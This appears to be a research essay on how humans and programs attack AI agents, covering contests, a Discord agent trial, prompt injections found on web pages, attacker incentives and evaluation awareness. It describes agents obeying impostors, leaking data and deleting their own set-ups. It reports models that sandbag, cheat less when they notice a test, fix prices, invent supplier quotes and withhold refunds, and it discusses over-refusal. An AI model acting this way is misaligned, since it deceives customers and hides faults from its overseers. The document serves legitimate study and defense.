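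A model that resists every attack on a fixed list can still fail against others. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed the human attacks from the follow-up contest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. None worked, and the one recorded success turned out to be a grading error. But GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across several sets of strong attacks that a program had written and that the model had not seen in training.

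This is one reason to repeat the contests. Gray Swan held five more rounds between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents in the scaffolds that companies use. This removes one weakness of the earlier contests, in which participants mostly tested models in scaffolds built for the contests.

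### Attackers and ordinary users on the same applications

Everyone in a contest is trying to break something. NIST's ARIA pilot also included people who weren't, so it is the closest to a direct comparison between the two groups. But its field testers followed NIST's scenarios, and its applications were chatbots, not agents with tools.

NIST (2025) published scores for three of them. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application's answers are invalid or unreliable.

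| Application | Scripted prompts | Red team | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. In the scripted test, the travel planner looked almost faultless and the meal planner looked poor. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Branching Out* that users may have missed faults in the meal planner that trained evaluators caught, that the planner may have struggled with single automated prompts, or that the script may have been unlike real meal planning. The last explanation has some support, since the script had only eight meal prompts and one asked for hamburgers as raw as possible.

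The TV guide scored poorly with field testers mainly because they found its answers unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. When NIST's annotators judged only whether the applications had broken their rules, the red team's conversations scored worse than the field testers' for all three applications.

The users were also poor at noticing broken rules. Field testers of the TV guide gave it a risk score of zero for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave the same kind of session 3.26 for rule violations. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because annotators also counted withholding something harmless as a violation. Still, a person who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler, just as a customer who doesn't know the returns policy can't report that an agent broke it. An operator who relies on complaints during a pilot will miss such errors. The annotators also found the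 task hard, and in an early round they could not decide in 111 of 741 judgments.

Greenberg and colleagues base these results on only 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They give no estimate of uncertainty, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the red teamers were openly recruited. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then invited 30 of the top scorers to a security conference, where they attacked office software from four providers. A third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, recruited people from nine countries to look for cultural and linguistic bias.

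Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers can't cover everything that might go wrong. They may know too much about the system, they look for harms the developer has defined, and they tend to resemble one another. The Singapore exercise is the most convincing example, because an insult that people in one country recognise immediately may mean nothing to a tester in another. But the paper describes the exercises without counting what they found, so its evidence is mostly illustrative. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that large field tests have a practical advantage, because no developer can anticipate thousands of people's questions and train a model on them.

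### Six agents in a shared chat

Participants in all these exercises had a list of things to make the system do. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the attackers chose their own goals. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents that operated on private servers of the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a lasting memory and its own virtual computer. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

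The agents often obeyed strangers. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about missing emails, claimed to be short of time and asked for a table of recent messages. Ash supplied details of 124 emails, most unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's mail. When the researcher requested the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it without removing the number.

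The agents were also bad at verifying people's identities. A researcher changed their display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash, and Ash noticed because the account's ID hadn't changed. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the failed attempt. This time Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. Andon Labs had reported a similar trick with a copied Slack profile about six months earlier, so only the change of channel was new.

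Other failures happened when Ash tried to protect someone or make amends. A researcher asked it to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some persuasion it wiped its own email set-up. This left its owner without a working mail agent, and the secret was still in the mailbox. Ash also published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them rejected every apology until Ash had erased names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Its owner reversed that promise with a single message.

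Some attacks worked slowly. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the server, then later edited them. Ash followed the new rules and removed people from the chat. Another researcher told two agents to keep answering each other. Nobody gave them a reason to stop, and nine days later they were still replying. They had used about 60,000 tokens by then, which is a small expense.

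The agents resisted many of the attacks that security researchers would try first. They ignored encoded commands, instructions inside an image and messages disguised as system settings, including more than 14 variations on false authority. This suggests that their training covered familiar tricks better than social pressure. The evidence is thin, though, because at the average success rate of the spring 2025 contest, all 14 of 14 independent attempts would usually fail.

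The choice of model may also explain part of the contrast. Ash, Jarvis and two other agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the remaining two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Ash and Jarvis account for most of the serious failures. The Claude agents also carried out commands for people who did not own them, but the study can't show whether the weakness is general to agents or specific to Kimi.

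Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures exist, and one example of each is enough to do that. They did not try to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every failed attempt. Their paper presents eleven main cases, but one is really a success, in which two agents work out together how to download research papers.

### What creativity amounts to

It is tempting to credit the human attackers with creativity and leave it there. These trials contain enough detail to be more specific.

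Entirely new types of attack seem to be rare. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attacks in the follow-up contest, then reduced the labels to 27 strategies. The most successful strategy was text that imitates the agent's own reasoning. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% overall, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed it among the common methods seen in the spring. Knowing the best type of attack therefore helps only a little, and much must depend on how well the attacker carries it out. The labelling could have hidden some new types of attack, because it sorted even unfamiliar ones into the 27 groups.

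Local knowledge helped the impostor in the Discord trial, who knew the owner's name and discovered that a private channel had no record of earlier warnings. The newsroom's forged documents also depended on it, since they presented colleagues as board members. Contest participants needed little local knowledge because the organisers showed them the conversation so far and told them exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would have to find these things out for themselves, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Because the organisers chose the targets, participants also couldn't show that one had been overlooked.

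Persistence explains much of outsiders' success. The average participant in the follow-up contest made almost 600 attempts. On another Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In the Discord trial, several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded.

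Successes in the follow-up contest accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout its 270,000 attempts. The count includes the same method applied to a new model or scenario, so the rate could have held steady even if few new weaknesses were left to find. A better measure would be the number of distinct weaknesses found per thousand attempts, which neither contest reports.

The contests show little sign of cooperation. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families each came from a single person. People competing for prizes have little reason to share a good method. The researchers on Discord, by contrast, helped one another. One caught Ash contradicting itself, which gave a colleague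 more to accuse it of, and another reused the display-name trick to make Ash send its contacts a false accusation about an invented person.

A large contest may therefore be valuable mainly for finding a few exceptional attackers. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results, and the American organisers used their public exercise to pick 30 people for the conference. A company could hire such people directly and do without the other several hundred if it knew who they were, but it usually doesn't know before the contest.

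This gives a different reason for inviting outsiders from the one Kennedy and colleagues offer. Organisers who want to find talent can stop inviting everyone once they have found it, but those who want to cover many languages, habits and kinds of knowledge need the whole crowd each time. The two Gray Swan contests better support finding talent as the reason, perhaps because their fixed targets rewarded skill more than variety.

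### Programs that write attacks

If persistence and skilful variation account for most successful attacks, a program should be able to provide both. OpenAI trained a program called GPT-Red to do this. It receives a goal, such as obtaining private data, and a place to put its text, such as a single search result or email. It drafts an attack, runs it against a copy of the defending agent, reads the result and revises the draft. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward when its final attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

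In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training the attacker against many different defenders made it search for each one's particular weakness. A crowd has some of this variety without this training because its members start with different ideas.

The researchers then removed the human attacks from the follow-up contest's scenarios and let programs write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it could not test its drafts and did better when it could. GPT-Red did best. This is strong evidence that programs can outperform people at this kind of task. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, while the humans had three weeks to divide among 13 anonymous models.

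A trial outside the laboratory, on a vending machine in OpenAI's office, provides stronger evidence. The machine comes from Andon Labs and is run by an AI agent much like Claudius. GPT-Red received a description of it and a simulation for practice. It had to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It managed all three on the real machine by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This internal test found the same weakness that people exploited in Andon's other deployments, which was that the agent could not check who was giving it orders.

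GPT-Red's most striking method in other scenarios was to write text that the defending agent mistook for its own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues call this method independently novel at the time of discovery. GPT-Red's version was elaborate, but human attackers had used the general method in spring 2025. GPT-Red probably learned through training what people had already found by trial and error, which shows that it can rediscover a good idea but not that it can find one before people do.

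Someone at OpenAI chose the goal in all these tests and, in most of them, where the attack would go. Wallace and colleagues concede that humans may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. In the Discord trial, for example, nobody had asked the researchers to see whether an agent would destroy its own email set-up to keep a stranger's secret. The person who led Ash to do this had only wanted to learn whether it would reveal the secret to its owner. Once somebody has described such a failure, a program can look for it in every new version of an agent.

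None of these studies compared a crowd, an expert team and a program on the same unfamiliar agent, with the same number of attempts and no list of targets. For attacks with a known goal, the evidence now favours programs, which can repeat the search whenever the agent changes. The shop could have a program test its $100 refund limit every night, but it would still need a tester or a customer to think of using a gift card before it learned that gift cards were a problem.

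## What users and testers gain from breaking an agent

People who try to break an agent tend to choose goals that reward them, while an attack program pursues whatever goal its owner sets. A customer may want a refund, a prankster may want a funny screenshot, and a reporter may want a story, so they look for different faults in the same agent.

### Gains, costs and penalties

The table compares the usual incentives of seven groups. A person can belong to more than one group. For example, an employee might start out joking with the agent but become serious when it offers something valuable.

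| Group | Gain | Cost of an attempt | Penalty if caught | Failure they look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed red teamers | A wage, whether or not the attack works | Paid working time | None | Harms on the employer's list |
| Contest entrants | Prizes, rank, perhaps a job | Minutes of their own time | None within the rules | Whatever the rules count as a break |
| Staff | A laugh, cheap snacks | A message between other tasks | Some teasing | Absurd orders and discounts |
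| Journalists | A story | Hours, on salary | None if the operator invited them | A failure readers grasp at once |
| Bargain hunters | Goods or money | A few minutes | A refusal, a closed account, or a fraud charge for a serious lie | A concession the operator will honour |
| Pranksters | An audience | A minute or two | Almost none | Something funny in one screenshot |
| Criminals | Money or data | Very little per target once the text exists | Prosecution, if anyone identifies them | A payment or leak that nobody notices |

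For somebody who only wants money, another attempt is worthwhile as long as

*p* × *G* > *c* + *q* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *c* the cost of the attempt, *q* the chance of a penalty and *F* its size. Suppose customers of the invented shop try for a $100 refund they aren't owed, and about 3.4% of attempts succeed, as in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. An attempt is then worth $3.40 on average. If it takes two minutes and the customer values an hour at $20, it costs 67 cents. For a customer who would pay $50 to keep their account, trying is financially worthwhile unless the shop closes the account in response to more than about one in 18 attempts. Most customers are honest and less skilled than contest entrants, but by this estimate the shop can't rely much on failed attempts to discourage dishonest ones.

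The size of the prize pool suggests that most contest entrants weren't there for the money. The organisers offered $171,800, and participants made about 1.8 million attempts, so the prizes averaged less than ten cents per attempt. A few people could win far more than that, but the others must have overestimated their chances or enjoyed the work.

### Curiosity, fun and an audience

Interviews support the second explanation. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly in the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included security professionals, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

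Most participants attacked models in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could take up an unplanned hour or two. Many were also worried about the technology, and one wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could quickly break a company's safeguards. Others hoped to be hired or wanted attention online. One participant got ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales* and reached about 100,000 people.

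These motives affected what they looked for. Several played games with a known target, such as getting the model to explain how to cook methamphetamine or suggest crimes. Anyone can quickly see whether such an attack has worked, so it suits both a game and a post. Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and occasionally a whole day if they planned to write an article about it. People therefore seem to search longer when they expect to publish, as did the reporter who sent Claudius more than 140 messages.

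A contest can influence people in the same way. Inie and colleagues note that entrants in an earlier competition, HackAPrompt, nearly always had to make the model output the sentence "I have been PWNED". They question whether this affected the strategies people used. A fixed sentence is easy to score, but a shop's customers wouldn't be trying to get one from an agent.

The interviews provide little evidence about thieves. The researchers define red teaming as non-malicious and looked for people who shared their methods openly. Their participants also attacked chatbots that had nothing to give away. The findings therefore apply better to staff and pranksters than to bargain hunters or criminals.

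Anthropic reports that employees persuaded Claudius, the agent running its office shop, to end all its messages with a particular emoji, only for amusement. Others tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price, which would have made them a real profit. Andon Labs describes a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language algorithms. Its vending machine agent wrote an email to MIT about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it.

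### Famous failures and what they cost

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. A screenshot of the exchange spread widely, and the dealership took the chatbot down but never sold him the car. The chatbot could only write messages, so it could not transfer the car or take payment.

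DPD, a parcel company, had a similar embarrassment in January 2024. Its chatbot could not help Ashley Beauchamp, a customer in London, find a missing parcel, so he amused himself by getting it to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. The incident did some damage to DPD's reputation and temporarily interrupted a service, but the company lost no goods. If DPD's explanation is correct, the update introduced the fault, and more thorough testing of the earlier version would not have found it.

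In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Taco Bell was reconsidering where to use the voice AI that took orders at more than 500 of its drive-throughs. In one popular video, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water and an employee took over. There is no evidence that the restaurant filled the order. The system had handled about two million orders by then, so the clip is almost no help in estimating how often it failed. Its everyday mistakes and delays probably cost the company more than the water order did, but Taco Bell has not published figures for either.

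The 99% discount at Andon's café in Stockholm also amounted to less than it sounds. A customer wrote to Mona, the agent that managed the café, claimed to have been given the discount and asked how to apply it. In the exchange that Petersson showed in his talk, Mona accepted the claim and told the customer to mention it at the till, where a barista could adjust the price by hand. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that people made and served the coffee, so a barista could still have refused. Petersson does not say whether anyone got the discount. Even if someone did, the loss on one order would be tiny compared with the roughly $6,000 that the café lost under the same model, much of it through over-ordering.

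None of these four cases involved a documented loss of goods. A prankster can stop as soon as the agent has written something ridiculous, because the goal is a screenshot. Air Canada, however, had to pay after a customer relied on its chatbot's answer, which did damage partly because it was ordinary and believable rather than ridiculous.

Manipulating an agent can do harm. The Chevrolet and DPD systems could only talk, but newer agents can issue refunds and place orders, and the journalists who tricked Claudius took home real goods. Public cases come mostly from people who wanted an audience, such as pranksters, because a bargain hunter who has found a way to get $100 refunds has every reason to keep quiet about it. An operator has to check its accounts to find the unreported cases.

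### The press as testers

Journalists are good at finding elaborate failures because they have time and skill and don't need to profit from the goods. But they also need readers, and a shop giving away a PlayStation makes a better story than one whose token bill nearly equals its sales, even though the token bill would close the business sooner. A reporter who spent a week with an agent might never notice if it overcharged every customer by 1%.

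The press can also find mundane failures. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in March 2024 that the chatbot wrongly said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. The Markup had asked the sort of questions a business owner might ask, without any tricks. As with Air Canada's chatbot, an internal check could have found these errors.

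The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down, calling it unusable and saying it cost about half a million dollars. Nobody has documented a business that broke the law because of the chatbot's advice, but such harm would be hard to trace, because a waiter who loses tips has no way of knowing that the employer consulted a chatbot.

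The errors made news because a government was advising people to break its own laws. Reporters would probably have ignored a private company's chatbot that was just as wrong about a kettle warranty. Press coverage can therefore reveal that a kind of failure exists, but it is nearly useless for ranking failures by how much harm they do.

Reporters sometimes publish attacks that fail. About 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon agent assigned to buy essentials for people attending a conference. It refused to supply edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented the request as official, but Vendo rejected that too. Forged documents had worked on Claudius and its CEO agent in a newsroom a few months earlier, so Vendo's refusal may be progress. But the two trials used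 different letters, tasks and amounts of effort, and nobody at Fortune seems to have argued with the agent for days.

### What attackers put on web pages

Criminals rarely publicize their attacks, but some attacks leave traces that anyone can look for. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an archive from October 2025 for almost 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They found real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Searching two more databases, which cover internet servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

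The table shows their apparent aims. Some injections have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Sites | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return a long list of random numbers |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
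| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secrets or the system's instructions |

Site operators wrote 78% of these injections themselves, and many apparently wanted AI programs to stop copying their pages. Most of the people who wrote injections were not trying to rob anyone. For a site operator, an injection takes one line of code, carries no obvious penalty and works on every visiting program at once.

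Laboratories concentrate on much worse outcomes, such as the concealed harmful actions that most scenarios in Gray Swan's follow-up contest called for. The injections on real pages were cruder and less effective. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models told to summarise the page, using four versions of each page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial closed models did so in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models did worst, following the instruction in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human readers. The models had no tools in this experiment, so it doesn't show how often a real agent would take a harmful action.

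The search would have missed many of the attacks that thieves have most reason to use, so finding only 13 theft attempts among 15,387 injections does not show that laboratories worry too much about theft. The search looked for blunt, familiar phrases, so a polite false invoice would not have matched. This is also partly why 99% of the injections it found openly tried to replace the AI's task. The archive lacks private emails, which someone who wants money from the invented shop would use to reach its agent instead of waiting for it to visit a public page. It also lacks most pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection to AI agents while hiding it from the archive's crawler.

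Google ran a similar search in 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. It found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI programs away, including a page that sends them an endless stream of text. A few injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but they looked like amateur experiments. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects more of them because capable agents are more valuable targets, which raises *G* in the formula, and attackers can now automate their work, which lowers *c*.

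Some injections already have a clear criminal purpose. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed AI reviewer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten more injections that the security company Forcepoint found, for purposes such as financial fraud and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services.

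The most instructive example asks for only $3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a piece of software, which the security company Zscaler discovered. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. An owner might never notice a $3 payment, and an approval rule for large sums would not stop it. The same site also tried to cheat human programmers, so adding instructions for agents probably cost the attacker very little. (Zscaler, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products and benefit from publicity about such threats.)

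A laboratory is right to test for severe attacks even if they are rare, but it should also test for common ones. For example, a supplier might put text on its page telling AI programs to return random numbers, just to annoy companies that copy its catalogue. If a shop's agent reads that page, it could place a nonsensical order, even though the supplier has never heard of the shop.

### Bored staff and copied tricks

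The appeal of breaking an agent can also fade. Anthropic's employees eventually tried to trick Claudius less often, and Anthropic suspected that the novelty was wearing off. A shop that sees incidents fall during a staff pilot should therefore check whether attempts have fallen too. Otherwise it may credit a fix for a drop that happened because testers lost interest.

With the public, a single success can instead lead to more attempts, because once somebody publishes wording that works, other people no longer have to search for it. If such a message won the shop's $100 refund half the time, a two-minute attempt would be worth $50 on average instead of $3.40. Many customers who would never spend an hour inventing a story might paste a published one.

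There is some evidence of such copying. Bakke joined in after other people had posted screenshots of the Chevrolet chatbot doing things unrelated to cars. Professional red teamers told Inie and colleagues that they collected methods partly by following what people did on Twitter. One interviewee who had gathered known attacks in a blog post received a complaint that publicising them would encourage more. On the web, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. One template appears on 1,018 sites, although a single operator or software package could be responsible for all the copies.

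An injection on a web page also keeps working after its author has lost interest. The researchers found that, of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

But publication also warns the operator. The dealership and DPD both withdrew their chatbots soon after the screenshots appeared. A published trick is therefore likely to be common for a short time, while a private one may remain rare but work for months. The shop could catch published tricks by watching for a sudden rise in similar messages. To catch private ones, it would do better to compare refunds with returned goods.

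### The customer who gets nothing

GPT-5.5, which replaced Gemini as the café's manager, was much harder to manipulate, according to Petersson. When an influencer offered to advertise the café to a claimed 17,000 followers in return for something free, the agent refused outright. Petersson thought the offer looked like a worthwhile investment and guessed that OpenAI's training against jailbreaks had made the model too suspicious.

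He may be right, but one refusal is weak evidence. The followers might have been fake or lived far from Stockholm, and many human café owners turn down such offers. Accepting could also have encouraged other people who claim large followings to ask for the same. If the agent made a mistake, it was to consider only accepting or refusing. It could have looked up the account, or promised a free coffee once the post had appeared. The café would then have lost nothing if the influencer was lying.

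The cause is uncertain too. Andon changed the whole model, so the refusal could come from training against jailbreaks, from a stricter reading of the instruction to make a profit, or from chance. An experimenter could send the same offer to both models several times, with and without proof of the followers. If GPT-5.5 refused even with proof, excessive caution would be the more likely explanation. Andon's agents do accept some proposals from strangers. One of its AI-run radio stations sold an advertising slot for $250.

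Excessive caution can cost more than the fraud it prevents. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the invented shop for refunds and 20 of them are lying. A stricter agent stops ten more of the liars, which saves $1,000 at $100 each, but it wrongly refuses 3% of the 980 honest customers, or about 29 people. If the shop loses more than about $34 in future profit from each of them, the stricter agent costs more than it saves.

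None of the groups in the table has much reason to look for wrong refusals. Red teamers and contest entrants get no credit when an agent refuses, and a screenshot of a polite refusal is dull. A bargain hunter who is refused tries something else. An honest customer may complain or just shop elsewhere. Laboratory tests that score only the prevention of harm also miss wrong refusals. To find them, the shop would have to test valid but unusual requests, such as a refund for a present bought by someone else, and count wrong refusals as well as wrong payments.

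## Agents that notice they are being tested

An agent may treat a tester who plays a customer differently from a real customer if it can tell them apart, even when both send exactly the same words. In that case, the test shows only how the agent treats testers, and evaluation awareness could hide a failure even from a developer who tested the right situation thousands of times.

### Clues, and how researchers look for suspicion

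A model has only the text it receives to judge whether it is being tested. The newsletter issue *Import AI 415* (Clark, 2025) quotes the reasoning of several models that noticed a test. One inferred from a multiple-choice format that the question might be part of an evaluation. Another remarked that real users tend to be less structured and formal.

Agents can find more clues that they are being tested than chatbots can, because a tester has to make up a whole workplace for them. Anthropic found that the instructions, tools and code invented by its automated tester, Petri, often contain details that give the test away. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) adds that inconsistent responses from tools can do the same. For example, a customer of the invented shop might have five years of orders on an account opened yesterday.

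Researchers often look for signs that a model suspects a test by searching its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Researchers can also show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it was real. This measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it suspected one during the conversation, and Anthropic points out that nobody knows how well calibrated the answers are. Anthropic instead pairs a test transcript with a real one and measures how often the test seems more realistic.

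None of these methods shows whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. To find out, researchers have to change that suspicion and keep the rest of the test the same.

### Which way the error goes

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task containing a honeypot, an opportunity to cheat that a tester has left as bait. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

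The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so peralice calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a stronger cue than anything a model would normally find. But another of peralice's observations points the same way. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring. A developer who tested it only with honeypots would have overestimated its honesty.

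Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse or less capable than it is. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of attempts. The paper also notes that a model can recognise a safety test but misjudge what the testers want. For instance, it might conclude that it must follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones, to pass.

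The size and direction of the error caused by evaluation awareness depend on the model and on what it infers about the test's purpose. A developer therefore can't correct for the error by assuming that real behaviour will always be somewhat worse than the test result.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business, shows how hard such results can be to interpret. In Vending-Bench 2, the second version, an agent runs one machine for a simulated year. It uses internet search, email and payment tools to find suppliers, negotiate with them and pay them. It also stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Software simulates the suppliers' replies and the customers' purchases, so no real person receives the agent's emails.

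Epoch AI, a research group, says the second version added dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. Petersson says a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about ten for a τ-bench conversation. Andon gives every model the same simple scaffold because, Backlund told Latent Space, they wanted to test the model and not a particular scaffold.

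In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each have their own vending machine. They can undercut one another or make deals by email, using pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Andon gives the agents a goal that misconduct would help them reach, but doesn't ask them to misbehave. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. In an email to a rival, quoted by Inc., it proposed charging $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3.00 for water, and said that another competitor was already coordinating with it. It also invented quotes from other suppliers to get lower prices. It told a customer called Bonnie that it would refund $3.50 but did not send the money. In its reasoning, it called withholding the money dishonest and decided to pay, then decided to skip the refund because "every dollar matters".

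In a competition reported in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. It then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). It also fabricated supplier bids and finished with a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

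This is quite unlike the behaviour of Andon's real machines, whose best-known fault was giving too much away. The simulation exposed serious misconduct that the small public trials had not shown. One reason is that Claudius had no competing agents to conspire with. In both trials, it also ran on older versions of Claude than the simulation used. Andon's San Francisco shop ran for a time on Opus 4.7, which had behaved deceptively in the simulation, but the shop had no AI rivals either.

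### A customer who does not exist

In June 2026 Andon tested Claude Fable 5. When a simulated customer asked for a refund for a defective item, the model reasoned that it could skip the refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Petersson calls this "fair enough", because no real person would lose anything. On this view, the refund tells us little about how Fable 5 would treat a real customer, just as robbing a bank in a video game tells us little about the player. The model's other reasoning fits this view less well. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". If the model first thought that the rule applied in a simulation, the simulation can't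 fully explain why it later considered breaking the rule.

Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon tried to induce it, although the fraud would not have hurt any real person either. Andon speculates that the model avoids misconduct that would be easy to detect but engages in kinds that are harder to detect, such as quietly agreeing on prices. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing. To separate these explanations, Andon could give the same model opportunities to commit several crimes that differ in how easy they are to detect, and vary how obvious the simulation is.

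The comparison between models is inconclusive. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, although Andon found that its rate of coordination was still more than double after adjusting for this. The models' training also differed, because Anthropic had dropped a part of Opus 4.8's training that was meant to teach business skills, according to Petersson. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model earned much less and fell for scam suppliers, but that Andon found no deception by it. Opus 4.8 may have behaved better partly because it was less intent on winning.

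Even if Fable 5 would pay any customer it believed to be real, an operator would still have to worry that it would cheat a real customer it mistook for a simulated one. How often this would happen depends on how well models can tell the two apart.

### What the laboratories have measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. The first is how often the model classified a finished conversation as a test when asked. The second is how often its chain of thought stated that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The third is metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model's work.

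| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
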